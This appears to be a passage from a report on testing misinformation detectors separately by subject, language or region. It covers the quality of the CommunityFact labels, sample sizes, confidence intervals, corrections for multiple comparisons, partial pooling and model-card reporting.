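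X also never displays a note that vouches for a post, so raters agreed that every post behind the benchmark was misleading. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied posts that users had asked Grok to verify. Of the posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4 percent true. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes vouching for posts in that sample, and X displayed none of them. Wrongly rejecting accurate but surprising posts would lower a detector's score on CommunityFact only slightly, because few of the benchmark's true claims come from such posts.

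### How good the labels are

Singh and colleagues checked 361 examples themselves, and the labels matched their judgement of the facts in 90.3 percent. Some mismatches arose because GPT-5.5 had changed the strength of a statement, for instance from "the highest" to "among the highest". Others involved disputed questions such as the status of Kashmir. The true rate of agreement could be lower, because the checkers could see the note and the label.

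Singh and colleagues give only one agreement figure for all ten slices. If it applied equally to each, a system that always agreed with the checkers would score about 90, but Grok and Gemini both scored above 92 on Japanese finance. The labels in that slice may contain fewer errors, or the high scores may be due to chance, since the slice has only 127 claims. The systems may also have retrieved the same material the note writers used, or the notes themselves. The researchers ran the searches months after the notes appeared and describe no step to keep the notes out of the results.

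The subject labels are not fully reliable. GPT-5.5 assigned a subject to each note, and each claim took the subject of its note. The researchers agreed with GPT-5.5's choice in 96.7 percent of examples, and a majority of paid crowd workers agreed in 89.0 percent. The method can give odd results, such as a published example labeled as Portuguese finance in which the claim is that the Brazilian Psychiatric Association had named someone a mental health partner.

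Some of the labels also come from other AI systems. X began accepting notes from automated writers in September 2025, although volunteers still rate them. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) reports that these writers produced 5.6 percent of all notes in December 2025, and that 20.2 percent of their notes that month reached helpful status, compared with 8.9 percent of human notes over the whole seven-month study. At those rates, AI systems wrote about one in eight of December's helpful notes. Most of the English political test claims come from around that month.

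Singh and colleagues designed their process so that anyone can rerun it on newer notes. A version built from 2026 notes would rely far more on notes written by AI. In the first three weeks of May, eight automated accounts wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Scores on that version would partly measure whether one AI system agrees with another that may have searched the same web pages. Researchers can identify the automated accounts in X's public data, so a new release could report separate scores for claims from human and AI notes.

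## How to test each domain separately, and why it is hard

In this section, a domain is any group of claims that a tester wants to score separately. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) call separate scoring disaggregated evaluation and set out the choices behind it, using face-analysis systems as their example. Separate scores are easy to calculate, but they mislead if the domains mix subjects, hold too few claims or differ in difficulty. Singh and colleagues treat separate scores for every domain as a basic requirement, yet their main results table gives those scores without any measure of uncertainty.

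### Sorting claims into domains

A claim that a governor's vaccine mandate broke state law belongs to both health and politics. If a tester files it under both, the domains overlap and their scores no longer average to the overall accuracy. Giving each claim one main subject avoids this, and a second label lets the tester score the overlap separately. Errors can be more common in the overlap than in either domain as a whole. In face classification, for example, Gender Shades, a study described by Barocas and colleagues, found that commercial classifiers made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women or darker-skinned people overall.

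Testers often use a language model to assign subjects, and a small error rate can badly distort the score for a small domain. Suppose a test set holds 9,000 political claims, of which a detector gets 90 percent right, and 1,000 health claims, of which it gets 60 percent right. A topic labeller that is 95 percent accurate on each subject labels 950 health claims and 450 political ones as health. The measured accuracy on health is then 69.6 percent, which hides about a third of the real gap between the two subjects. Correcting this takes fairly little work, because a person only has to check the 1,400 claims labelled health, not all 10,000. That check would miss the 50 health claims labelled political, but their absence would barely change the score.

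### Failing groups that nobody named

Some weak groups don't match any label in the data. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this hidden stratification. One of their examples is a model that detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist who read through its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall score hid the model's weakness on untreated patients, who are in the most danger, because 80 percent of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain.

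Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such groups:

- An expert lists the important subgroups in advance and labels the test set accordingly. This revealed that a hip-fracture model with a sensitivity (recall) of 98.1 percent caught only 90.0 percent of subtle fractures. It can't reveal a group that the expert didn't think of.
- A person reads the system's errors and looks for patterns, as the radiologist did. This takes less labelling, but a rare group may never catch the reader's eye.
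- An algorithm groups the test items by the model's internal features, and the tester compares error rates between the groups. On the chest X-rays, 17 percent of the images in the high-error group had drains, against 84 percent in the low-error group. On a set of bone X-rays, the same method failed to separate the weak groups.

Grouping by internal features may miss the cause of errors, because training pushes neural networks to ignore variation that doesn't help with the task (*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, 2026). Grouping by recorded attributes can also miss important failures, which don't always match the information available to developers (*Beyond Metadata*, 2026).

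Misinformation detectors have hidden groups of the same kind. In their review of 40 errors, Usmanova and colleagues found two that no subject label would pick out: ironic posts that mock climate denial, which ClimateCheck labels as if they were literal, and biomedical claims that use "inhibits" where the relevant abstract uses "suppresses".

Reading through a detector's mistakes can suggest a weakness but not confirm it. If 30 percent of the mistakes are on ironic posts, the detector does worse on those posts than on others only if they make up less than 30 percent of the claims tested. The tester also needs to check the weakness on new claims, because a group chosen for its errors will look bad on the claims used to choose it.

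### How many claims a domain needs

Usmanova and colleagues wanted to compare general and climate claims within AVeriTeC, but only six of the 500 claims in the test set were about climate. SANCTUARY got five of those six right (83.3 percent), compared with 70.9 percent overall. The researchers drew no conclusion about the effect of subject, which was reasonable with so few claims.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true accuracy in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula. For an accuracy *a* on *n* claims, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n), and the interval is *a* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For five right out of six, this gives 54 to 113 percent, which is impossible. The formula needs a reasonably large sample. The Wilson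 interval works better on small ones:

(a + z²/2n ± z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Slice | Accuracy | Claims | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate claims in AVeriTeC (SANCTUARY) | 83% | 6 | 44% to 97% |
| French finance, if accuracy were 77% | 77% | 106 | 68% to 84% |
| Africa in Global-Liar (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 66% | 100 | 56% to 75% |
| North America in Global-Liar (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 97% | 100 | 92% to 99% |

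Six claims are too few to show whether SANCTUARY is much better or much worse on climate. Even with a hundred claims, Sonnet's African score is uncertain by nine or ten points either way. Error rates are even less certain, because each is calculated from only part of the slice. The French finance slice has 38 false claims, so a detector that caught 28 of them would have a recall of 74 percent, with an interval of 58 to 85 percent.

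Macro-F1 has no such simple formula, so researchers usually bootstrap it: they draw claims from the test set at random with replacement and recompute the score many times. Usmanova and colleagues did this 1,000 times and counted a difference as significant only if the two scores' confidence intervals did not overlap. That rule is too strict, because for two independent scores with equal standard errors it requires a gap of 3.9 standard errors, while an ordinary 5 percent test requires 2.8.

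To plan a test, the tester decides what gap matters and works out how many claims would reveal it. For true accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each domain is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventions. The test should raise a false alarm only 5 percent of the time when there is no gap, and it should detect a real gap of this size 80 percent of the time (the test's power).

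| True accuracies | Claims needed in each domain |
|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 80 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,100 |
| 80% and 78% | 6,500 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many claims. With 100 claims per region, a test would detect a true gap between 80 and 70 percent only about 38 percent of the time, so finding no significant difference would be very weak evidence that there is no gap.

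Comparing two detectors takes fewer claims when both are tested on the same ones, because the same claims tend to be hard for both. Miller's paired formula uses the difference between the two detectors' results on each claim, which cancels out some of this shared difficulty. If the results have a correlation of 0.5, about 550 shared claims are enough to distinguish 80 percent accuracy from 75 percent. This method doesn't work for comparing two domains, because they contain different claims.

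All these figures assume that the claims are independent. Singh and colleagues often took several claims from one Community Note, and Tiller and colleagues' 50 answers per health subject came from ten questions put to five chatbots. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlated results. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, they tripled the standard error. If the five chatbots always succeeded or failed together on a question, the standard error of a 50 percent result would be 16 percentage points instead of 7.

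### Gaps that appear by chance

When a test covers many domains, a detector's scores will differ between them even if it is equally accurate in all of them. If a detector is 80 percent accurate in each of ten domains, and the test has 100 claims per domain, chance alone would put its best and worst scores about 12 points apart on average. If the tester checks each domain for a shortfall at the 5 percent level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

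Corrections for multiple tests require stronger evidence for each gap. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real gap. Suppose five domains have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.02, 0.045 and 0.30. Without correction, four gaps pass the 5 percent test. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure, which leaves two. The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares them with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 and accepts every gap up to the largest p-value that passes, which leaves three. Holm limits the chance of any false alarm, and Benjamini-Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps reported. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first search for weak domains, where missing one is worse than checking one too many.

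Large samples don't remove the need to correct for multiple comparisons. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a free software library for significance tests, to reanalyse nine language models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after Holm's correction for all 36 possible comparisons. A rough calculation suggests that all three would have been significant without the correction.

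The same correction can be applied to CommunityFact, where Grok's macro-F1 was 92.5 on Japanese finance and 77.0 on French finance. Treating these scores as accuracies gives a p-value of about 0.001 for the difference. Ten slices make 45 possible pairs, so the corrected p-value is about 45 × 0.001 = 0.045, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Macro-F1 is usually noisier than accuracy, so this p-value is probably too low.

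### Borrowing strength across domains

A tester with small domains doesn't have to choose between trusting each noisy score and trusting only the average. Partial pooling moves each score towards the average, and moves the scores with the least data furthest:

estimate = m + w(x − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here *x* is the domain's observed accuracy, *m* is the average over domains and *n* is the number of claims. σ² is the variance of a single result, about 0.16 when accuracy is near 80 percent. τ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies across domains. The tester estimates it by subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance and taking the square root. If ten domains of 100 claims have scores with a standard deviation of 7.2 points, and sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of 4 points, τ is √(7.2² − 4²), or about 6 points.

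With an average of 80 percent and a τ of 6 points, a domain where the detector got half the claims right would come out as follows:

| Claims in the domain | Observed accuracy | Weight w | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 0.12 | 76% |
| 100 | 50% | 0.69 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.96 | 51% |

This is the same as adding about 44 imaginary claims to each domain, 80 percent of them answered correctly.

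Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, tested such methods on hospital records. In a sample of 5,000 patients, only six were Hispanic women over 80. They drew many samples from about 74,000 admissions and compared each estimate with the true value in the full set. Partial pooling and their own regression method were substantially more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer.

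Pooling can hide the differences between domains that the tester is looking for. If the detector gets half of all climate claims wrong but the test includes only six of them, a pooled estimate of 76 percent would conceal the problem. Testers should therefore print the raw counts beside every pooled estimate. They can also limit which domains borrow from one another. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) lets a subdomain borrow only from others in the same domain, so cancer claims would borrow from vaccine claims but not from election claims. That seems the better default for misinformation, because detectors handle subjects so differently.

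Herlihy and colleagues' regression also estimates performance on a combination partly from groups that share one of its traits, and a related test checks whether performance is worse than the separate effects of those traits predict. On CommunityFact, GPT-5-nano with search scored 81.2 on English politics, 74.0 on English finance and 73.3 on French politics. If the losses from changing subject and changing language added up, it would score 66.1 on French finance. It scored 59.5, about one standard error lower, so there is little evidence of a special problem with French finance. On Japanese finance, however, it scored 11.6 points above the equivalent prediction, about two and a half standard errors.

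### Telling a harder domain from a worse detector

A low score can mean that a detector handles a domain badly or that the domain is hard for any detector. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will usually score differently on groups whose data differ. Comparing scores alone therefore doesn't prove whether a model treats two groups equally well.

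One suggestion is to reweight the test items so that the groups match on whatever else affects the score. Suppose a detector gets 90 percent of simple claims and 60 percent of complicated ones right in every subject, and that 80 percent of the political claims but only 40 percent of the health claims are simple. It scores 84 percent on politics and 72 percent on health. Weighting the health claims to match the political mix raises the health score to 84 percent, so the whole gap comes from the different mix of simple and complicated claims. People who use the detector for health will still get 72 percent accuracy, so a report should include both scores.

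Differences in how data is collected can mislead in the same way. Barocas and colleagues mention a US government test in which face-recognition systems missed more matches for Asian faces, possibly because more time had passed between the photographs. A comparison of regions could be distorted similarly if the claims from one region are older than those from another. A tester can use only claims from the same months, or include a range of dates in every region. The second is better because it can reveal a weakness that appears only on recent claims.

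Reweighting cannot correct for a selection process that nobody understands. Pfohl and colleagues show that if an example's chance of entering the data depends on both its label and its content, a model that predicts well on those data can still give misleading probabilities in use. Fact-checkers select claims in roughly this way, since they look for statements that seem false and concern certain subjects.

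Reference points help to interpret a low score, and the tester needs them for each domain separately:

| Finding in the weak domain | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Human checkers also disagree more there | The claims or labels are ambiguous |
| Every detector scores lower there | The domain is harder, or its labels are worse |
| One detector falls much further than the rest | That detector has a weakness |
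| Correct evidence closes the gap | The search step is failing |
| Correct evidence leaves the gap | The model misjudges evidence, or the labels are wrong |
| A word-count classifier scores about as well | The detector adds little there, or the wording gives away the labels |

*DEPART* (2026) applies the comparison between systems to multilingual tests, splitting the variation between languages into a part that belongs to the language itself and parts that depend on the model or the benchmark. It needs a hierarchical model, a more general form of partial pooling, because many combinations of language and benchmark have only one observation. By the same logic, if most detectors lose 15 points on health and one loses 30, we can attribute 15 points to the domain and the other 15 to that detector. However, detectors built from similar training data may share a weakness that this method would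 wrongly attribute to the domain.

### A protocol

These remedies combine into a test that a platform or a researcher could run:

1. Before testing, write down the domains, the main measure and the smallest gap that matters.
2. Draw the same number of claims for each domain, preferably from the stream that the detector will check.
3. Use claims that first appeared after the training data of every model in the system ended, and record their dates.
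4. Have two people label each claim independently, and report their agreement by domain.
5. Run the reference tests in every domain.
6. Report both error rates and the share of abstentions for each domain, with intervals.
7. Reweight the domain scores to the deployment mix, and print the worst domain score beside the result.

Equal sampling loses little precision in the overall score. The standard error of the reweighted accuracy is √(Σ *s*²*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*), where *s* is a domain's share in use, *a* is the detector's accuracy in that domain and *n* is the number of claims tested there. For the invented detector and the health ministry's mix from the earlier example, 300 claims per domain give a standard error of 1.3 points, the same to one decimal as 1,200 claims drawn at random from that mix. On the politics-heavy mix, equal sampling gives 1.2 points and random sampling gives 0.9. But equal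 sampling reduces the standard error for science from 8 points to 3, because a random sample of 1,200 would contain only 36 science claims.

Estimating the miss rate takes a large sample, because only false claims count towards it. If 20 percent of incoming claims are false, 300 claims contain about 60 false ones, and a miss rate of 20 percent has an interval of 12 to 32 percent. Testers can't balance true and false claims beforehand, since they don't know the labels until somebody has checked the claims. They can keep sampling until each domain has enough false claims, then reweight the results to match the base rate.

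Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting errors instead of successes because readers tend to overlook differences between scores close to 100. On Global-Liar, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for North America and Africa is easier to see as 3 errors per 100 statements for North America and 34 for Africa, an elevenfold difference.

The lowest domain score is also biased downwards, because a domain can come last partly through bad luck. If ten domains all had a true score of 80 percent and were tested on 100 claims each, the lowest measured score would average about 74 percent. Testers can avoid this bias by using half the claims to find the worst domain and the other half to measure it.

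*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes publishing a one- or two-page document, called a model card, with each released model. The card states the model's intended uses, uses that are out of scope, the test data and the decision threshold. It gives results for single groups and for combinations of groups, with confidence intervals. For a classifier, the paper recommends reporting four error rates: the false positive rate, the false negative rate, the share of flagged items that are really fine and the share of passed items that are really bad. For the detector in this report's first table of counts, the last two are 4 of 16 flags (25 percent) and 8 of 84 passes (about 10 percent). These two rates depend on the base rate, so a card for a misinformation detector would have to calculate them for the expected mix of fine and bad items.

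Mitchell and colleagues also suggest a second, deliberately harder test set. For a detector meant for English health claims, this set could include a few hundred translated claims. Their sample model card for Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, shows why each version needs a new card. The first version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. Detectors built on a commercial chatbot may need new cards often, since the company can replace the underlying model at any time.

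### Cost and selective reporting

The strongest objection to testing each domain separately is the time labelling takes, which statistical software does not reduce. If a fact-checker spends four hours on a claim, labelling 300 claims in each of ten domains takes 12,000 hours, or about seven years of one person's work, and a second labeller would add to that.

Evaluators can test ten domains in two stages. A first round with 100 claims per domain would probably find any 20-point gap. A second round with 300 new claims in each of the three weakest domains would then measure those properly. This takes 1,900 claims, compared with 3,000 for testing all ten domains with 300 claims each, and the second round needs a correction for only three tests instead of ten. However, the first round could miss a 10-point gap.

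If a detector's answers vary from run to run, asking it about each claim several times also makes its score more precise. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Four answers per question then halve the variance of the score, as doubling the number of questions would. Further answers help less, and in this example they can't reduce the variance by more than two-thirds in total. Running a model four times costs far less than labelling twice as many claims.

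Reusing published fact-checks is even cheaper, but a detector may find the verdicts through web search, and the mix of claims reflects what journalists chose to check. Published fact-checks still seem adequate for a first round of testing. A platform that can't afford a proper test in some domain can leave those claims to people, which is better than assuming that the detector's average accuracy applies there.

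Selective reporting is a fair worry, since a developer with 40 separate scores can advertise only the best five. Mitchell and colleagues admit that a model card depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. But a single score can also mislead, because the mix of domains behind it can determine which detector ranks first. With separate scores, a buyer can at least see which domains are missing.

Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test hypotheses fixed in advance, from exploratory ones, which look for problems. They consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory. A developer who publishes the domains and sample sizes before the test, and every result afterwards, has much less room to select favourable results. Outside testers are more credible but usually see only the system's outputs, so the developer may have to give them the training cut-off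 dates and search logs.

Publishing the test claims lets others verify the results, but the claims and their labels may then enter the training data of later models, and detectors that search the web can find them. A reasonable compromise is to publish each round's claims only after that round ends.
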